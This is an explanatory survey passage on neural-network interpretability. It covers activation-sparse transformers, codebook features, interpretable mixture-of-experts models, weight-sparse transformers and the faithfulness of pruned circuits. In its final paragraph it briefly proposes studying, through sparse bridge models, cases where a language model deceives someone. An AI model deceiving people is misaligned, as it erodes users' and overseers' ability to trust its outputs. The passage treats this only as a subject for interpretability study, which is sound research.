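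The score favours strong activations because the procedure picked active test passages in proportion to activation strength. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random units and judged that each responds to a specific concept, such as loud noises or the moral of a story. One responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It responds at half its maximum activation to "a" in "a lion or a bear", and at a tenth to "that" and "it" in sentences with no obvious surprise. The unit's label fits its strong activations much better than its weak ones, which is the problem Elhage and colleagues had warned about.

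### How much extra width the limit requires

Allowing fewer active units increases the prediction error, and adding units reduces it. Korznikov and colleagues fitted one formula to all 35 models:

error = 1.696 × M^(-0.038) × K^(-0.015)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 divides it by 8, which multiplies the error by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this increase, the layer has to be wider by a factor r such that:

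r^0.038 = 8^0.015

r = 8^(0.015 / 0.038) ≈ 2.3

A layer with 2.3 times as many units should predict equally well with an eighth as many active. The factor of 2.3 ranges from about 1.9 to 3.0 when both exponents are taken to the extremes of their confidence intervals.

This figure covers only the step from 64 active units to eight. The model with no limit reaches the same error with 1,024 units per layer, so going from no limit to K = 8 required eight times as many units. The program also has to calculate every unit's total to find the largest eight, so inactive units still require computation.

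Width can't grow indefinitely either, because a larger share of units is almost never active in wider models. That share was 3.5% in the model with M = 32 and K = 8, and 22.9% at M = 64. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the fit doesn't show how much the errors would vary between training runs.

### Circuits of about twelve units

For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked units by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until the circuit was faithful enough. The resulting circuit of 11 units had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Ablating 11 random units left the probability almost unchanged.

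Some units in the circuit respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others represent a named character and hunger. Later units make verbs more likely, and the final ones make "eat" more likely. When the researchers forced the hunger unit to a large negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This result supports the label "hunger" better than a list of passages that activate the unit would.

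They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 units. The median size was 12 and the range was 3 to 49.

Some faithful circuits were not necessary for the predictions they reproduced. For a prompt about a girl who "brushed her hair and looked in the", three units were enough to reproduce the prediction "mirror", but ablating them left 90% of its probability. Other units evidently supported the same prediction. Even when each circuit had 20 units, ablating the circuit left more than a fifth of the original probability in five of the 16 cases.

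The limit on active units helps explain the median circuit size of 12, because only 40 units, eight in each of five layers, can be active at any one token. Korznikov and colleagues don't give circuit sizes for the models without this limit, so readers can't tell how much smaller these circuits are. The prompts were also easy, since the model gave every target word a probability above 0.8. The circuits contain only feed-forward units, so they don't explain how attention moves information between words.

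### Testing other methods against known units

Each feed-forward layer in the Sparse Transformer adds up a few known vectors, one for each active unit, so researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder finds the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues used the model's middle layer to compare an autoencoder with a *transcoder*, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input rather than from the output itself.

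The transcoder and the autoencoder each had 8,192 features and could use eight at a time (K = 8), so either could have matched the true vectors exactly. For each unit, the researchers found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar to the unit's own. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, compared with about 0.24 for random vectors in a space of this size. The transcoder also did better when the researchers changed K or limited the features in other ways, with three random seeds for each setting.

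These results favour transcoders but are discouraging for both methods. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and 0.465 to about 62 degrees. Yet the autoencoder reconstructed the output with a normalised error of only 0.036, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct the output well with any convenient set of vectors, while a transcoder also has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs.

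They then reversed the experiment by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate the 8,192-unit sparse one. Each sparse unit corresponded mainly to about 20 units in the smaller layer, and each unit in the smaller layer corresponded mainly to about 150 sparse units. One unit in the smaller layer combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together" and time expressions after "upon". This is good evidence that compressing readable units into a narrower layer produces polysemantic ones, and it comes from a network trained on real text, whereas the earlier toy models used artificial features.

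Korznikov and colleagues also report that features which often occur together end up in the same units of the smaller layer. In the toy models, by contrast, features that never occur together tended to share a dimension. These results may not conflict, because the first comes from averaging the smaller layer's activations over the moments when a sparse unit is active. Two sparse units that are active at the same moments would get similar averages even if the smaller layer represented them separately.

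The model is tiny, and simple stories contain little world knowledge or abstract reasoning. Korznikov and colleagues say that the model's units mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. It is unknown whether a limit of this kind would produce equally clear units for law or mathematics.

### Codebook features

The units selected in the Sparse Transformer can still be active to any degree, so differences in strength can carry extra information. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) removed these differences in *Codebook Features*. They took trained transformers, inserted a list of learned vectors, or *codes*, after some of the layers, and trained the networks further. After each of these layers, the network replaces the activations with the sum of the k codes most similar to them.

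Suppose the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and k is 1. Activations of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.2) are both closest to the first code, so the next layer receives (1, 0) in both cases. Each code is either on or off, so the next layer receives no weak activations.

Tamkin and colleagues first used artificial sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which leads to ten others. The network had to distinguish hundreds of combinations of states and digits, but its layers had only 128 units. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single unit at the same recall. Replacing one state's codes with another's in the feed-forward layers made the network predict as if the machine were in the other state.

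The network in this test had lost much of its accuracy in exchange for clear codes. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder for a person to read than one code. A fairer comparison would score the codes of a network that performs as well as the original.

Using codes also made predictions substantially worse on ordinary text. A model with 410 million weights, trained further on Wikipedia, had a next-token error of 2.41. With eight codes active at a time after each attention head, the error was 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. Codes again matched simple text patterns better than single units did, but Tamkin and colleagues had favored the codes by first picking ones that looked interpretable.

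Their best evidence on text comes from changing what the model writes. Without intervention, 7.5% of its passages mentioned football. Replacing one code with a football code at each chosen point throughout generation raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. It can still be hard to tell what a code represents from the words that activate it. One code related to fighting was active on "the" but not on the next word, "quarrel", perhaps because the model stores information in nearby tokens.

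### Whether ordinary experts have single meanings

Many language models already use only some of their units for each token, to save computation. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) show in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that such a layer is equivalent to one wide, sparse layer. With eight experts of 1,000 units each and two chosen per token, the wide layer has 8,000 units, and at least 6,000 of them are inactive for any given token.

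The limit applies to experts, though, so any number of units within a chosen expert can be active at once. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that these units can still be polysemantic, and Korznikov and colleagues agree.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers evidence that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to represent fewer concepts each than units in ordinary models. It tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from the activations of k units. If a concept has its own unit, one unit should be enough. Classifiers using a single unit often came close to the best possible score in mixture-of-experts models, while those for ordinary models did much worse with one unit and needed more to catch up. The paper covered twelve models and found a clearer effect in those that used fewer experts at once.

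This test shows that many concepts have a unit that detects them well, but not that each unit detects only one concept. A unit that detects French perfectly in the test passages might also respond to something those passages don't contain. A mixture-of-experts model may also have more units to choose from, which makes it easier to find one that detects a given concept well.

Researchers disagree more about whether a single description can cover an entire expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *RouterInterp* proposes that each expert handles a collection of separate, fine-grained features. Both papers reject the popular idea that one expert handles biology and another handles law. Even if every unit in an expert is perfectly clear, the expert could still perform several unrelated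 tasks.

### Experts designed to be readable

Yang and colleagues built MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model in which activity is sparse within each expert as well as across experts. They first trained small transformers on written chess games, where the board position gives a known set of properties to look for. For each property, they found the unit that detected it best, then averaged the scores. Wider layers scored higher, reaching 0.53 at the largest width, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder trained on a narrower model, with a similar total number of weights. Wider layers also have more units to pick from, which raises the score somewhat even if the typical unit is no clearer. Limiting how many units were active usually raised the score too, but the strictest limit wasn't always the best.

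MoE-X uses experts that set negative totals to zero and a router that prefers those with the fewest active units. Running every expert to count its active units would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from each expert's weights. It treats the units' totals as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

expected active units = number of units × Φ(μ/σ)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For an expert with 1,000 units, μ/σ = -1 gives about 159 active units and μ/σ = 0 gives 500, so the router ranks an expert with μ/σ = -1 higher. An expert with few active units isn't necessarily useful for the token, but training can adjust the weights so that the useful experts have few active units.

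Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison doesn't show how the design would affect a modern model's performance.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, increase the number of experts instead. They argue that models with few experts force each one to cover unrelated subjects, and give every feed-forward layer 262,144. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each expert from two parts, with 512 choices for each:

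512 × 512 = 262,144 experts

512 + 512 = 1,024 stored parts

The experts are therefore not independent. In one version, the two parts are an expert's first and second layers, so 512 experts share each first layer and compute the same hidden activations. They differ only in how they use those activations.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with ordinary models trained on the same amount of text. The better version of the largest Monet, with 4.1 billion weights, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, while an ordinary model with 3.8 billion weights averaged 52.0%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. Replacing the feed-forward outputs of another model, Gemma 2 2B, with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions lowered its average from 57.1% to 47.3%. Building sparsity in from the start seems to lower scores much less than forcing a finished model to run on an autoencoder's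 features, although researchers can read those features without replacing the model's outputs.

Park and colleagues also report that they could change the model's knowledge of particular domains and languages, and reduce toxic text, without harming its general performance. Part of their evidence that each expert has a single meaning comes from examples they chose, and some of these don't fit the expert's label. The router sends tokens from chemical formulas such as HClO and SO₂ to an expert labelled "Chemical Compounds", but also sends it the "F" in "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be names of products or recipes. Either the label is too narrow or the expert covers more than one thing, even though it is one of 262,144.

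## Networks in which most connections are removed

Limiting how many units can be active makes each unit easier to name, but a unit may still have a weight for every number in the previous layer, so tracing how it gets its value can mean reading thousands of weights. Another design removes most of these connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They hoped people could then follow a computation through a few connections.

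### Why fewer connections should help

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using all its weights, so it doesn't favor networks that keep concepts in separate units. In the earlier house example, one network had separate hidden units for size and age, and an equally accurate one had units for their sum and difference. If size and age are the two inputs, the first network needs two nonzero weights into the hidden layer and the second needs four. If the output depends only on size, the first network needs one nonzero weight from the hidden layer to the output and the second needs two.

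When a network can have only a limited number of nonzero weights, mixing several concepts in one neuron uses up connections that could reduce the error elsewhere. The limit therefore discourages mixing during training, though it doesn't prevent it.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models start with all their weights in use. After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target. Suppose a table has four weights and the program keeps two (the changes are much larger than in a real step):

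| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0 | -0.30 | 0 |
| After the ordinary update | 0.48 | 0.02 | -0.25 | 0.27 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The fourth connection has replaced the third. Training therefore decides which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

The models also mildly limit activity, allowing about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much gave a worse combination of prediction error and circuit size. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has a far stricter limit, allowing only eight of 8,192 units to be active.

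One part of the network stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. A person can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

A typical model had eight layers and represented each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, called *channels*, that passed from layer to layer. The training text was Python code written by OpenAI's language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

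### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different commands.

For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A circuit's *nodes* are individual units, single numbers inside an attention layer, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One unit that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

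The program gives each node a mask that either keeps the node's activation or replaces it with its average over the training text. It learns the masks by reducing the sum of the task error and a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Each mask applies to every prompt and every token, so all examples use the same circuit. The usual target was a task error of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the correct continuation a probability of about 0.86.

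Circuits in the sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a loss-matched dense model.

Counting edges does favour sparse models, though. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model in which 90% of those weights are zero has ten, even though the same nodes take part. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision transformer that had weights removed after training. Its circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than the original model's but, on average, slightly more nodes. Fewer edges leave a person less to trace, but they don't show that the network has separated its concepts.

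Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but raised its prediction error. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both, because the same number of connections could go in more places. Training for longer improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. In this task, the opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either (" or ('. An early feed-forward layer computes two values from it:

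| Token | "Quote detector" | "Quote type" |
|---|---|---|
| (" | positive | positive |
| (' | positive | negative |

A later attention layer finds the opening quotation mark by comparing the current token's query with a key supplied by the quote detector. The quote type supplies the value, which is the information the layer takes from the opening mark to identify it.

Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark, and the key is 0 at nine other tokens. Applying softmax to the products of query and key gives:

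weight on the opening mark = e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 0.94

If the quote type is 1 for a double quotation mark, -1 for a single one and 0 for any other token, the attention layer outputs 0.94 or -0.94. The model closes the string with a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

This description treats the query as a constant. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the prediction error by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the error by 0.000147. The constant is a good approximation, but it loses about 18% of what the query contributes.

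The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two units and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The others could serve different purposes. Gao and colleagues checked what the nodes do throughout the training text and found that only some have a single meaning there. In the clearest case, which they chose as an example, an attention output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

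### The bracket counter and its predicted mistakes

Another task is to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is a list inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, the model does this in three steps:

1. Certain channels detect opening brackets.
2. An attention layer gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the text.
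3. A later attention layer checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The description implies that the model should make certain mistakes, because an average depends on the length of the text and includes brackets that have nothing to do with the list. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
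|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | two (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. On long lists, its failures closely followed the activation of the channel that holds the average. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the long-list test used the complete model rather than the pruned circuit, and the examples were unlike those the researchers used to find the circuit.

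Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists. They may compute an average too, which would make the sparse model useful for understanding them, but small models could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The three-step description leaves out parts of the model. Gao and colleagues removed 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward units that seemed redundant, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. They checked that the removed parts did nearly the same job as the ones they kept, but they warn that careless rescaling could hide superposition. The six remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find this circuit without knowing the task.

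A third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, also needs two attention steps. When the code sets a variable called "current" to a set or a string, one attention layer copies the variable's name to the token for its value. When the name appears again, a later layer finds the token holding the copied name and retrieves the type from it. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, but each still took about a day of a researcher's time.

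### When pruning finds a circuit the model does not use

Pruning a model to find a small circuit can also produce a misleading one. Suppose three nodes respond to male names, and they change the score for the word "is" by 2, -1 and -1. The effects cancel, so the full model has no tendency to predict "is" after a male name. If the program keeps only the first node, the pruned model has that tendency because the two nodes that offset it are gone, even though the remaining weights come from the full model.

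A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the OpenAI study in 2026 and found that this is a practical problem. The researcher trained the new models on simple children's stories and measured circuits by number of nodes, which avoids the bias in counting edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly held up, and the circuits again looked interpretable.

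The researcher then tested whether the circuits were faithful to the full model. In one ordinary task, a circuit of around ten nodes could complete a phrase with "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version, the word counted as correct was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The full model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the designated word more than 95% of the probability. Although the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, someone shown only those 30 nodes might think the full model performs the task.

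Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In the full model, an attention layer picked out the name to choose the pronoun. One pruned circuit had lost this step. It gave equal weight to every token, and worked only because the values it had kept were near zero everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model, but negative for female names after pruning.

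The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. Two rules fit such prompts equally well:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have mostly used something like the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they used only the second rule.

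Several different circuits can therefore fit the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this *circuit non-uniqueness*, and counts it as strong when two circuits that each preserve performance share few connections. In the pronoun experiment, the circuits also behaved differently on new examples, so at least some of them did not describe the model accurately.

Part of the problem may come from normalisation, which can enlarge weak signals, as it did in the SoLU models. If 20 nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, a circuit that keeps only two of them can still produce a strong signal. Preventing this made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise more like the full model in the larger of two networks, but less like it in the smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

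These experiments replaced ablated activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. The replicator switched to zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes.

### How far the original tests answer the criticism

Gao and colleagues had also run the reverse test, ablating only the nodes in a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. The model's performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The nonsense circuit could not pass this test, because the full model cannot perform the nonsense task.

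A circuit can be necessary to the full model and still have the other faults. The pronoun circuit that lost its attention pattern still used values from the name, which the full model presumably needs too. Ablating those values would harm the model, so the circuit could look necessary even though it omits an important step. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because its description also predicted new mistakes.

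A stricter approach, *causal scrubbing*, would test the description itself. If two activations supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them shouldn't change the network's behavior. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, setting it to any value it takes on ordinary text, instead of only its average, shouldn't change the behavior either. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet this standard.

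Researchers disagree about what to use in place of an ablated activation. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that replacing activations with either zeros or averages puts the network in an unusual state, so a pruned circuit may show how the network compensates rather than how it normally works. It instead uses activations from an altered input, such as a sentence with the pronoun's gender reversed.

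Swapping activations between paired prompts can miss nodes that a circuit needs. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap leaves the name unchanged and the test would miss the nodes that copy it. Gao and colleagues found that circuits tested this way easily got good scores but left out parts of the computation.

The replicator concluded that the results reveal a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, since training and the search for circuits are separate steps. But the claim that sparse models have much smaller circuits depends on the search, so someone needs to repeat the comparison with a more faithful method.

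### Describing single weights

Another way to study a sparse model is to skip the search for circuits and ask when each weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for a random sample of nonzero feed-forward weights. Their method uses text like that on which each model was trained, so it isn't limited to a few chosen tasks:

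1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those tokens and their neighbours to a language model, and have it write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a small piece of code, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this avoids.
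4. Do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the error by 0.0010. If keeping it only on tokens where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0008, those tokens recover 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 - 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

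Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose the best rule using one piece of text and tested it on others:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The last column is the better guide because many of the dense models' passes depended on which text the experimenters used. By that measure, the gap between sparse and dense models is wider, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description.

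The two story models are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture. A sparse model has far fewer weights, so each one tends to have a larger effect that is easier to describe. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed reliably, while the dense models had very few high-impact weights. Weights in the sparse models still passed more often than weights of similar impact in the dense models, so the size of the effect doesn't explain the whole difference. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

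Some weights can't pass because the rules use only a few nearby tokens and so can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit scored -0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could use tokens up to eight positions back. The method also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it does then.

Even so, the weights showed details that a unit's name would leave out. A unit in the Python model appeared to detect numbers, but some of its nine incoming weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. In the story model, a unit that seemed to detect verbs of speech had positive weights for words such as "whispered" and "shouted", and negative weights for words such as "thought" and "believed". Looking only at the texts that activate this unit would not reveal that verbs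 of thinking suppress it.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on suitable blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for other arithmetic. Many units also stop activating during training, which wastes computation.

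Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the computation required, but that unstructured sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. They also could not keep circuits interpretable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues suggest aiming for an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in the hope that larger dense models use similar circuits.

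Whether sparse training is worthwhile also depends on how hard dense models are to read. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recently argued that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, have one main function. (A pole seems to mean a unit's positive or negative activations.) thezvi considers the work important but some of the reactions to it exaggerated. If the estimate is right, people may not need sparse training to name most units, but each unit in a dense model would still have thousands of connections to trace.

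### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connected the two with *bridges*, one before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. A bridge is like a sparse autoencoder whose features are also the sparse model's activations, so a person can trace how one feature affects the next.

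Training reduces the sparse model's ordinary prediction error together with three others:

- the error in converting activations between the two models;
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the dense model runs the early layers and the sparse model runs the rest;
- the same difference when the sparse model runs the early layers and the dense model runs the rest.

Without the last two, the bridges could convert activations fairly accurately but lose the small differences that affect the output.

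To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and used a decoder to work out the matching change in the dense one. Suppose the channel for quote type is 3 after a double mark and -3 after a single one. Changing "double" to "single" means adding -6. If the decoder gives this channel the direction (0.2, -0.1) in the dense model, the matching change is:

-6 × (0.2, -0.1) = (-1.2, 0.6)

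Adding the real version of this change to a four-layer dense model made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, the researchers changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", where it should start a new line, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

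These two tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model can be used to find a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps. The researchers picked both channels by hand, and the dense model was small.

Other evidence on whether sparse and dense models work alike is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens sparse and dense models have trouble with overlap about as much as they do for two dense models trained from different random starting points. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. They found that the connections in the two models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance.

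Most of the apparent overlap between the same two models' most important attention heads disappeared when Sheng and Fu randomly broke the ties among the many heads with equal scores. But low overlap doesn't prove that the models use different methods, because two networks could carry out the same steps with different components.

Bridges might reduce the compute needed for sparse training if researchers want to understand only part of a dense model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of examples, such as cases where a model refuses a request or deceives someone. The sparse model would then have to reproduce only the computations behind that behaviour. Gao and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.
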